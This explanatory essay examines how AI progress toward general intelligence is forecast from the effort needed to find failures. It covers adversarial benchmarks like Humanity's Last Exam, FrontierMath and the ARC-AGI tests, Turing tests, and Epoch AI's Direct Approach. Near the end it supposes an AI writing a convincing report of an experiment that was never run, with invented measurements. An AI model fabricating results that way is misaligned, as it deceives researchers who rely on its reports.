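Some events come close. In the spring of 2025, 30 leading mathematicians spent two days in Berkeley trying to write problems that OpenAI's o4-mini would fail, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. The technology site ITC.ua reports a prize of $7,500 for each problem the model couldn't solve. That is hundreds of times what a failure cost in Adversarial NLI, but it is the amount the organizers would pay for a failure and doesn't measure the work needed to find one. The mathematicians were also looking for problems at the limits of their field,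 while the crowd workers in Adversarial NLI could use anything an ordinary reader would understand.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) tracks 100 questions from a workshop. In the first stage of testing, every model failed on 41 of them. By September 2026, about four months after the workshop, newer models had tried the questions, and only one question had gone unsolved in every stage. Known failures can therefore disappear quickly, but these results don't measure how long the same people would take to write another 41 questions that every model fails.

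The Leipzig results also show why searchers need to define failure. In one set of runs, a question counted as solved if the model got it right at least once in 20 attempts. One model got 19 of the solved questions right in only one to three of its 20 attempts. Someone who tried any of those questions once would most likely have seen a wrong answer. Finding a failure will take much less effort if one wrong answer is enough than if the model has to fail every time.

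With two comparable measurements, a forecaster could estimate a rough date by counting doublings of the search time, as with the time horizon. If a skilled person needs one hour to find a failure today, and the forecaster considers failures practically impossible to find at 1,000 hours, the search time has to double about ten times. That takes five years if it doubles every six months and ten years if it doubles every year. At present, the starting point and the doubling time are both guesses. Measuring them would be fairly cheap compared with the tests of paid work. A few dozen people could search for a week, other people could check what they found, and both groups could repeat the process a year later.

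### A search requirement in a dated forecast

Some forecasters already include an adversarial search for failures in their predictions. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives a 40% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could watch a video of a chess game and tell very reliably whether a player had broken the touch-move rule, which requires players to move a piece they have deliberately touched. The prediction counts as true only if testers or the public have had "ample opportunity" to look for videos of real games that the AI misjudges.

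The AI has to be about as reliable as a careful person who knows the rules, miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations, and give reasonable explanations in more than 90% of the cases that people find ambiguous. These requirements guard against an AI that does well on a prepared test but fails on the first unusual camera angle.

The wording still leaves room for dispute, because Ren and Khoja don't say how much opportunity is ample. The 1% limit is also hard to check by searching for errors, because people who search will pick difficult videos. The AI could fail on 10% of those while missing almost nothing in ordinary games. Whoever judges the prediction would need a random sample to check the limit and a separate search to look for weaknesses. By the rule of three, the AI would have to catch about 300 randomly chosen blatant violations without a miss to show that it meets the limit.

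Ren and Khoja set a different standard in another prediction. They give an 85% chance that AI's false statements of fact will be more or less a solved problem by the end of 2028. This prediction can come true even if experts can still cause such errors with specially crafted text, as long as most everyday users can't. An AI could therefore meet the standard years before experts run out of ways to make it fail.

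## Tests written to defeat current models

Some test authors deliberately look for failures by trying each question on the leading AI models and keeping only the ones the models get wrong. The share of questions they discard roughly indicates how hard it was to find failures at the time. A test reaches saturation when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Its lifetime, the time from release to saturation, shows how quickly AI companies can remove the failures it was built on.

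Screening makes early scores understate what models can do. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting any question right, and test writers ask it 1,000 questions once and keep the roughly 500 it misses. If they ask it those questions again, it will get about 250 right, so its score will rise from 0% to 50% with no change in the model. A forecaster should start the trend from a fresh run after the screening.

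### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of this kind is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also built the Remote Labor Index. Nearly 1,000 specialists competed for $500,000 in prizes by submitting questions from their own fields. The organizers tested each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer could pass only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

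The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. After expert review, 2,500 questions remained in the final exam. That is 5.4 attempts for each apparent model failure and 28 for each question in the exam. Crowd workers needed a similar number of tries to fool the weaker models of 2019 to 2021, but they were writing about short passages and photographs. By late 2024, people needed specialist knowledge to fool the models.

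The leading models scored below 10% when the exam came out in January 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools such as web search.

These scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do what people can, because hardly anyone could answer more than a few of the questions. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. An AI that can't answer it falls short of a specialist in bird anatomy, as nearly all people do.

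### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take a specialist weeks to solve. The Berkeley meeting with the $7,500 prizes was held to write problems for Tier 4. According to Scientific American's account of the meeting, the 30 mathematicians took two days to find ten problems that o4-mini could not solve, or about six person-days per problem.

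QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score on Tier 4 at about 5% when it came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The model later solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its release.

The corrected version has 43 problems instead of 50, so each is worth 2.3 points and Astra missed about one. Scores this high depend on how a company runs the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's launch post first listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath, then at 78%, then at 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version and setup.

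### When the answer key is wrong

If 15% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, even a perfect model would score only about 85%, because its correct answers to those questions would be marked wrong.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says the correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An error doesn't always make the listed answer wrong, but if all of these had, a perfect model could have scored only 58% on the original set.

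FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, reported in 2025 that published research contradicted the listed answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists had made only a few atoms of it, which lasted milliseconds, and that it may not be a gas. The exam's reviewers had been told they could skip verifying an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

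The exam's authors had experts check it too. The experts disagreed with about 15% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Experts can be wrong as well, but even the lower figure matters a great deal once models improve. If a model never matches a wrong key:

share of apparent failures caused by the key = e / (1 − score)

Here e is the share of questions with a wrong key. The table uses 15.4%, the authors' own figure.

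| Model's score | Apparent failures | Share caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 92% | 17% |
| 65% | 35% | 44% |
| 80% | 20% | 77% |

A forecaster who ignored this would see scores stall in the low 80s and might conclude that the remaining questions needed an ability AI lacked. A score well above 85% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match the key's wrong answers, perhaps after seeing them in training.

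Screening causes most of the high error rate. Models almost always fail a question with a wrong answer key, so screening keeps nearly all of these questions while removing most of the sound ones. If 15.4% of the 13,000 surviving questions had wrong keys, that is about 2,000 out of 70,000 attempts. Specialists who gave a wrong key in only 3% of attempts could therefore have produced an exam in which 15% of the keys are wrong. Better models cause screening to remove more sound questions, so the next exam written this way will have a higher share of errors unless its writers check more carefully.

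Correcting a test afterwards can bias the scores. The obvious questions to recheck are those where strong models agree with each other but not with the answer key. Rechecking only these misses wrong answers in the key that match the models' mistakes, so the corrected scores will be somewhat too high. For Tier 4, this could affect the last few points but doesn't explain the rise from 5%.

### Easy for people, hard for AI

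François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests and co-founded ARC Prize, says AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Expert exams can't be used to test this, because ordinary people fail them too.

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, gave Scientific American a broader version, in which AGI arrives when people can't come up with any problem that humans can solve and AI can't. By that definition, AGI hasn't arrived if even one mathematician can find a proof that AI can't, so AI should meet Chollet's standard earlier than Kamradt's, perhaps by years.

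Both versions are much easier to refute than to confirm. Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on ARC-AGI-3, says in the Push to Talk newsletter article *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that an unsolved test is strong evidence against AGI, but that solving it doesn't establish AGI.

ARC Prize measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and its *ARC-AGI Series* explains why the foundation doesn't define AGI by how much valuable work AI can automate. With enough training data, developers can make a system skilled at almost any task, so skill alone doesn't show whether it can learn something new. This is a reasonable view of intelligence, but it makes the tests less useful for forecasting when AI will be able to do most tasks. If companies can train AI to do payroll, contract review and programming one after another, AI could do most paid work while still failing puzzles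 that a child can solve.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet made ARC-AGI-1 himself in 2019, as a set of about 1,000 colored-grid puzzles with hidden rules. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the human baseline came from just two people, who scored 97% and 98%.

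The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of handwritten rules. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) says that such brute force could have reached 49% in 2020, so nearly half the puzzles were poor evidence of learning. The best score in the 2024 contest was 55.5%. OpenAI's o3 then solved about three quarters of the puzzles at great expense, and models from several companies passed 90% by the end of 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that the cost per puzzle fell 390-fold in a year, partly because newer systems generate fewer answers in parallel.

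ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires the solver to combine several rules or apply them in sequence. Weights & Biases' *Arc Prize unveils ARC AGI 2* reports that a panel of people scored close to 100%, with two attempts per puzzle and at a cost of $17 per puzzle. The leading models scored below 5% at first. By spring 2026, no model had reached 90%, but OpenAI's and Google's were getting close.

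Some of that progress did not require a large model. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program without a neural network that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. A puzzle that is hard for one kind of AI can be easy for another, so test writers who try their puzzles only on language models may overestimate how hard their test is.

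### Building ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 took far more work. ARC Prize hired eleven game developers and wrote its own game engine, because standard software was too slow to work with. Each idea began as a half-page description that the whole team criticized. The developer then built a prototype for colleagues to play, and finally strangers tried it.

*ARC-AGI-3* bars letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys from its games, and requires each game to differ from existing ones. To check that two of its own games differed enough, the team tested whether one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions. On every level except the first, which is meant to be easy, a player pressing buttons at random should win no more than once in 10,000 tries. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it on first sight.

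The team tested 414 candidate games on 486 people and ended up with 135. If each person did one session at $115 to $140, the testers would have cost between $56,000 and $68,000 before bonuses. The developers presumably cost much more. ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for its contest.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
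| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Find the rule behind a few grids | Find and combine several rules | Work out how to win a game |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Early AI score | about 20% | below 5% | below 1% |
| Time until AI passed 90% | about 6 years | more than a year | just over 5 months |

The last figure depends on which of GPT-6 Astra's two results one accepts.

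### Two scores for the same model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. After each move in a game, the model keeps the notes it wrote but loses the reasoning behind them.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness made its models look worse than they were. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them off, the model scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as much text. Both settings are standard in OpenAI's products.

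Kamradt had defended the simple harness by arguing that AGI shouldn't need one. He would accept anything a company builds into its public service for all customers, but not instructions that someone writes to help a model with these games. There was good evidence for excluding such instructions. With a harness built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

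OpenAI's settings are different, because they contain no advice about the games. By Kamradt's own rule they should count, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. ARC Prize gives these figures for GPT-6 Astra on the 55 hidden games used for commercial models:

| Harness | Best score | Cost of that run | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 |
| OpenAI's settings | 99.9% | $18,817 | $342 |

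OpenAI's launch post compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. TNW points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is right for measuring how much the models improved. But to decide whether anyone can still find games that people can win and AI can't, AI should have the best general-purpose setup available, so 99.9% is the relevant score. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the standard harness but cleared every level with one built by Nvidia.

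ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, and Astra's better run still cost 27 times as much. If prices fall five- to thirteenfold a year, as they have for tests of knowledge and reasoning, the difference will disappear in 15 months to two years.

### What 100% means for people

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, but this isn't a score in the sense that 62.7% is. It means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game. An AI's score also depends on how many moves it needs. For each level it completes:

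level score = (human baseline moves / AI's moves)²

An AI that completes every level in twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of that game's score. A model could therefore match people on the first level of one in every seven games, fail everything else, and score 1%.

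OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human baseline, but the estimate is plausible, since many testers didn't finish and half of those who did were slower than the median. The hidden games are harder for people too, so the average person would probably score below 48% on them. If so, Astra had passed the average person even with the standard harness.

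ARC Prize squares the ratio of baseline moves to the AI's moves to penalize brute force. The two best entries in its 2025 preview contest worked by trying as many actions as possible. To limit the cost, the foundation also stops an AI that uses five times the baseline number of moves on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since such a level would earn at most 4%. This is true for that level, but players have to complete the levels in order, so an AI that is slow to understand a game also loses the chance to do well on later levels.

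The scoring rules for ARC-AGI-3 changed soon after its launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a baseline set by the second-best of ten players, but the April version of the paper uses roughly the median of those who completed the level. The easier baseline made no practical difference while every model scored below 1%, but it would matter for a model close to human level. If a model needed 20 moves on a level where the second-best player needed 15 and the median player needed 20, it would score 56% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

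Tasks like these may not be easy for ordinary people. If two out of ten testers finish a game, most people can't do it on the first try, at least in the 20 to 30 minutes the testers had. ARC Prize replies that six or more people solved many of the games. The average person's score of 66% on ARC-AGI-2 raises the same doubt. A forecaster applying Chollet's criterion should set the share of people who must succeed for a task to count as easy, because the date will come earlier if that share is 90% than if it is 20%.

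### Training for the test

Companies can also beat a test by training for it. An AI can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and learn from the solutions, so little in the real test is new to it. ARC Prize believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not companies intended it. ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles that used numbers in place of colors, without telling it which number meant which color. The model still referred to the right colors in its reasoning, so it had probably seen many ARC puzzles in training.

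For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones and never reports official scores on the public set. It also asks companies whether they trained on ARC material. These precautions are sensible, but it can't check the answers, and companies can still train on thousands of invented games of the same general type.

If companies do this, how long a test lasts depends partly on how much they care about it. The first ARC contest offered $20,000 in prizes, compared with $2 million in 2026, and the largest AI companies began reporting ARC scores only when their models started doing well. ARC-AGI-1 might not have lasted six years with the attention ARC-AGI-3 received from its first day.

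Training AI for a test is a serious problem for Chollet's criterion, which concerns tasks that nobody prepared the AI for, but less of a problem for employers. If developers can remove any weakness within months of someone pointing it out, AI will soon be able to do most of the tasks that people list.

### Chollet's forecast and the shrinking lifetimes

Chollet expects AGI in the early 2030s, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. In effect, he predicts that the foundation will find a new gap between people and AI three or four more times before there are none left to find.

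The simplest check is to extrapolate the lifetimes, which fell from about 72 months for ARC-AGI-1 to just over five for ARC-AGI-3, or by almost three quarters with each version. At that rate, ARC-AGI-4 would last six weeks, ARC-AGI-5 less than two weeks, and all future versions together about two months. This shouldn't be taken literally, because it rests on three tests with different formats and is another curve that reaches its limit on a fixed date because of its shape.

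A more cautious forecaster could assume that each new test lasts as long as ARC-AGI-3 did. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) says that the foundation plans one release a year through version 5. If it keeps to that pace afterwards, ARC-AGI-6 will come out in spring 2029 and ARC-AGI-7 in spring 2030, and AI would beat each by autumn of the same year. If the tests were already available and companies took them one after another from September 2026, AI would beat ARC-AGI-6 in early 2028 and ARC-AGI-7 in the middle of that year.

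The forecast therefore includes about two years of waiting for people to write tests. ARC-AGI-3 took at least eight months to develop, longer than it lasted. Between tests, AI may have met Chollet's criterion, or it may still fail at an easy task that nobody has turned into a test. Chollet's date is slightly later than this schedule implies, so he may expect slower releases or tests that last longer.

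A test's lifetime also can't show how many gaps in AI's abilities are left. It measures how fast AI closes a gap once somebody has found it, and AI could close each one in a week while test designers kept finding new ones for decades. The number of ideas that designers reject because AI can already do them would be better evidence. In mid-2025, before ARC-AGI-3 came out, no AI had beaten a single level of any game in the ARC Prize Foundation's internal tests, so the designers had to find games that people could finish but hardly had to search for ones that AI would fail. If they have to discard dozens of ideas for a later version because AI can already do them, failures are becoming scarce. ARC Prize could publish the number of discarded ideas with each new test.

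The people closest to these tests have not been good at predicting how long AI would take to beat them. Donkers thought solving ARC-AGI-3 would require a completely new kind of AI, not just more money and computing power. ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could win the games, but Astra used 52% fewer per level on average. Before Astra's result, Chollet told Fast Company that rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize still holds that view, although it doesn't call Astra AGI.

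In April 2026, the foundation was already recruiting someone to lead work on ARC-AGI-4, according to *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (OnPage News, 2026). Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. In September, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test both that ability and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.

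Most people can't improve an AI system, and few can invent things on demand. A test of either ability would be valuable, but failing it wouldn't show that an AI struggles with something ordinary people find easy. If the foundation turns to such tests because it can no longer find simple puzzles that defeat AI, Chollet's original criterion may be close to being met, even if scores on the newest ARC test are still near zero.

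AI companies move on to other tests. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, lists the benchmark graphs OpenAI used to introduce GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. None of them covers Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath or the ARC tests.

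## Tests in which a judge tries to tell AI from a human

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In this kind of Turing test, the judge has a limited time to find something the AI does that a person wouldn't, and the AI passes if time runs out first. A pass is stronger evidence when the judge has more time and knows more about how AI fails.

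Suppose a judge asks one probing question a minute, and each has a 2% chance of exposing the AI. The AI will survive five minutes 90% of the time, but two hours only 9% of the time. To survive two hours half the time, it would need a risk of less than 0.6% per question. A better judge also makes the test harder. If a judge who knows the AI's habits has a 10% chance of exposing it with each question, it will survive five minutes only 59% of the time.

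### Five minutes and 24 hours

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published the best-known recent result in 2025. Their judges chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a human character, to be the person 73% of the time.

The experiment shows that AI can fool ordinary judges for five minutes, which is much less than being indistinguishable from a person. If the AI's messages had been just like a person's, judges would have chosen it as the human half the time. They chose it 73% of the time, so something in the conversations did separate the AI from the people, and the judges drew the wrong conclusion from it. A judge who had seen earlier results could have reversed their first impressions and been right about 73% of the time.

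The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have bet on whether a computer will pass a test much longer than a five-minute chat by 2029. Kurzweil says it will. *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, gives general rules and leaves the details to a committee. A page on the prediction market Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, quotes the format. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text message for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours, including six with the computer.

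Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus forecasters about the bet, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. In the same month, the median date on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 10, 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds of a pass before 2030. The second test isn't obviously harder. Its human participants have to help unmask the AI, but the AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of those participants. With five people and one AI, the AI would still pass if half the judges correctly identified it, three times as many as would by guessing. The gap between the forecasts may come partly from who answered, since 525 people forecast the bet and 175 forecast the other test.

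### Metaculus's AGI question

Metaculus also uses a two-hour test in its best-known question about AGI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question, lists four conditions that a single system has to meet:

| Area | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
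| Knowledge | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large exam, and at least 90% on average |
| Programming | Solve at least 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark with its first answer |

"Adversarial" means that the judges ask difficult questions designed to favor the people and reveal the computer. The system also has to be integrated enough to explain its exam answers or report its progress on the model car. AI that solves research-level mathematics should have little trouble with the exam or the programming, so the resolution date depends mostly on the conversation and the car. A forecaster who cares only about office work should therefore expect AI to do that work before this question resolves.

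On October 26, 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was November 8, 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The median had been July 2032 in August 2025 and about 2033 in early 2026, so most of the recent change happened within a few months.

The October median for "weakly general" AI was September 3, 2027. That question does not include the model car task, and its Turing test is an easier kind that was used in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability on dates before September 23, 2026, which had already passed. Some may not have updated their answers, or they may think AI has met the conditions but nobody has confirmed it.

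These dates are much earlier than some forecasters expected in 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question included the two-hour adversarial test, similar exam and programming conditions, and a video game in place of the car. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts, while the Metaculus forecast for its own question was 2040.

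The Metaculus question can resolve after a single successful demonstration. If an AI has a 20% chance of passing each time and companies organize ten tests, it has an 89% chance of passing at least one. The question can also resolve without a test, through a credible statement by the developers or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. It could therefore resolve well before AI can pass such tests reliably.

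AI could also pass such a test years after it becomes able to do most tasks. Companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as writing a cruel joke about a real person. If a judge makes such a request and only the person complies, the judge can identify the AI without having found anything it is unable to do. An AI could also give itself away by knowing too much or answering too fast. The organizers could prevent some of this by testing a model without the refusals or asking the people to refuse the same things.

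### Evidence per token

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, introduced in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), uses the same idea to make a forecast without holding a test. It estimates the computing power needed to train an AI whose writing an expert couldn't tell from a person's, then estimates when a company will have that much.

The calculation begins with how developers train a language model. They give it human text and have it predict each next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(P), where P is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss has two parts:

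loss = unpredictability of human text + gap

Nobody can predict human writing perfectly, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. The gap is the extra loss from differences between the model's probabilities and people's. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure it in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

The gap also measures how fast a judge can collect evidence. Suppose people continue a certain phrase with "however" 12% of the time, while the model does so 10% of the time. If the next word is "however," the odds that a person wrote the text rise by a factor of 1.2, which adds ln(1.2), or 0.18 nats, to the log-odds. Other words count against a human author. Over a long human text, the evidence for a human author grows on average by the size of the gap with each token. A judge who starts with even odds therefore needs:

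tokens needed = s × ln(target odds) / gap

Here s is the slowdown factor, or how many times more text a real judge needs than an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities exactly. If the gap is 0.01 nats per token, an ideal judge reaches odds of 10 to 1 after about 230 tokens, or roughly 170 words. A judge with s = 50 needs about 11,500 tokens, which is about two scientific papers at Epoch AI's estimated average of 5,600 tokens each.

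Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the length of output a judge needs to tell it from a human. Their example is a chess program that a grandmaster can tell from a human grandmaster only after 250 moves. Since most games end sooner, the program is presumably at least about as good as a grandmaster. The method's central assumption is that a model that is hard to tell from a competent human is itself competent.

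### From a length to a date

To turn this into a forecast, Epoch AI chooses a text length and calculates how small the gap must be for the AI to go unrecognized over that length. It bases the length on scientific papers, reasoning that AI able to do science would probably be transformative. For an average paper and a judge with a slowdown factor of 50, the gap can be at most about 0.021 nats.

A scaling law then links the gap to training. Barnett and Besiroglu take theirs from a 2022 DeepMind study by Hoffmann and colleagues, often called the Chinchilla study after a model DeepMind built to test it:

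gap = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training text, and the other four numbers come from fitting the curve to experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic unit of computing work. If developers divide computing power optimally between N and D, using ten times as much reduces the gap by about 30%. Halving the gap takes roughly 90 times as much computing power.

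By this formula, Chinchilla had a gap of about 0.25 nats, and the judge from the example would recognize its writing after around 470 tokens. Reducing the gap to 0.021 takes about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, or half a million times the 10^25 FLOP of the largest training run in 2023. If effective compute grows tenfold a year from mid-2023, a company will reach that level in early 2029. With fivefold growth, it will take until late 2031.

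Epoch AI's model does this many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, including the length, the slowdown factor, and the growth of spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency. With the default inputs of 2023, the median date for transformative AI was 2036 and the probability by 2050 was 70%, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

Hadshar also ran the model with inputs from the 2022 tournament. The median moved to 2052 with the experts' inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters', mainly because both groups expected spending on training to grow more slowly. The superforecasters put that growth at 6% to 11% a year, whereas Epoch AI's lowest estimate for 2015 to 2022 is 26%. The superforecasters' inputs produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave less than 4% when asked directly, with a definition based on economic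 growth of more than 15% in a year. Evidently they didn't believe that sufficient computing power would by itself lead to transformative AI.

### Why the compute figure is an upper bound

An AI can be very good at a task without resembling a person. The best chess programs are easy to tell from grandmasters because they play better. An AI might do excellent research in a style no scientist would use, or transform the economy without doing research at all. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat the compute needed to imitate a person as an upper bound on the compute the task requires, since developers may find a way to reach the same ability with less.

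Epoch AI converts its upper bound into a central estimate by moving every compute requirement two-sevenths of the way toward 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. This lowers a requirement of 10^32 FLOP to 10^30, which makes the date two years earlier if effective compute grows tenfold a year. The two-sevenths fraction is a guess, because nobody has measured how far the requirements should move. When a commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* objected to treating an upper bound as a forecast, the author gave a separate personal estimate, centered on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and with a standard deviation of about three powers of ten.

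The upper bound also holds only if the method's other assumptions are correct. In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere liked the approach but described its result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. If an assumption about scaling or the judge is wrong, the true requirement could be higher than that bound.

### How much depends on the judge

The compute requirement depends heavily on the slowdown factor. If the judge in the example is 10 times slower than an ideal one instead of 50, the AI needs a gap five times smaller, which takes roughly 36,000 times as much compute. Barnett and Besiroglu's estimates for the factor run from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 289 at the 85th, and that range alone changes the requirement by a factor of more than a billion.

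Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports how the model's median date changes with its inputs. In May 2024, the median was 2033. Changing the range for the slowdown factor from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved it to 2039, and a range of 2–5 moved it to 2076. Requiring the AI to remain unrecognized for ten times as long moved it to 2057. Convergence Analysis found none of these inputs wildly implausible.

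Barnett and Besiroglu suggest an experiment that could narrow the range. Researchers would show volunteers a text one word at a time and reward them for quick, well-calibrated judgments about whether a person wrote it. The researchers would then compare how many words the volunteers need with how many an ideal judge needs. Epoch AI says it has no reliable data of this kind, and its figures come from a poll of its own staff.

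Sempere doubts that one factor can describe human judges at all. Besides learning slowly from the evidence, people sometimes take it to mean the opposite of what it shows, as the judges of GPT-4.5 apparently did. Sempere also notes that an AI's writing may be nearly perfect except for an occasional obvious mistake. Suppose the AI makes one mistake per 2,000 tokens on average, each worth 20 nats of evidence, and is otherwise perfect. The average is still 0.01 nats per token, but an ideal judge now needs about 2,000 tokens instead of 230, and an ordinary reader may notice the mistake as quickly as the ideal judge does.

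If the other party in a Turing test writes 40 words a minute for half the time, the judge sees about 130 tokens in five minutes and 3,200 in two hours. With a slowdown factor of 50, even Chinchilla's gap would be small enough to escape detection for five minutes, but not for two hours. However, the judge in the Direct Approach only reads, while a judge in a Turing test can also ask questions. An adversarial judge can steer the conversation to subjects where the AI is weak and collect far more evidence per token than the average gap suggests. The Direct Approach therefore measures average-case performance, although it uses the language of an adversarial estimate.

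### Scaling, competence and newer training methods

The scaling law is another weak point, because the forecast applies it to training runs many thousands of times larger than those used to derive it. In 2024, Epoch researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that DeepMind's curve fit the data poorly. With their corrected curve, the example above needs about 3 × 10^28 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^30, and tenfold annual growth would reach that level around the end of 2026 instead of early 2029. When Convergence Analysis replaced DeepMind's curve with the corrected one in an older version of Epoch's model, the median moved from 2054 to 2044.

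The law also describes internet text, not scientific writing. A model that learns to imitate more kinds of web page may therefore lower its loss without getting any better at research.

Even a perfect imitation of a paper may not show competence. An AI could write a convincing report of an experiment that nobody carried out, with invented measurements that look just like real ones. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that a judge could use any shortcoming to recognize the AI, but this works only for shortcomings that are visible in the text. The argument is good for programming, since the judge can run the code, but much weaker for laboratory science, where someone would have to repeat the experiment.

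AI companies have also stopped relying on imitation alone. They first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program or a grader accepts, whether or not a person would have written them. A model can therefore become better at programming while its writing becomes easier to tell from a person's. This makes the upper bound less useful, because loss on human text no longer tracks much of the progress that matters. The bound could still hold, since the new methods may be the more efficient route that Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for.

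### The current version

Epoch AI's page for the Direct Approach now gives a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. In 2023, the group raised its estimates of how fast spending and algorithms improve and added the adjustment for the upper bound. Visitors have been unable to change the inputs since March 2024. RAND's review still listed the median as about 2033 in March 2026, so it helps to name the version when quoting the forecast.

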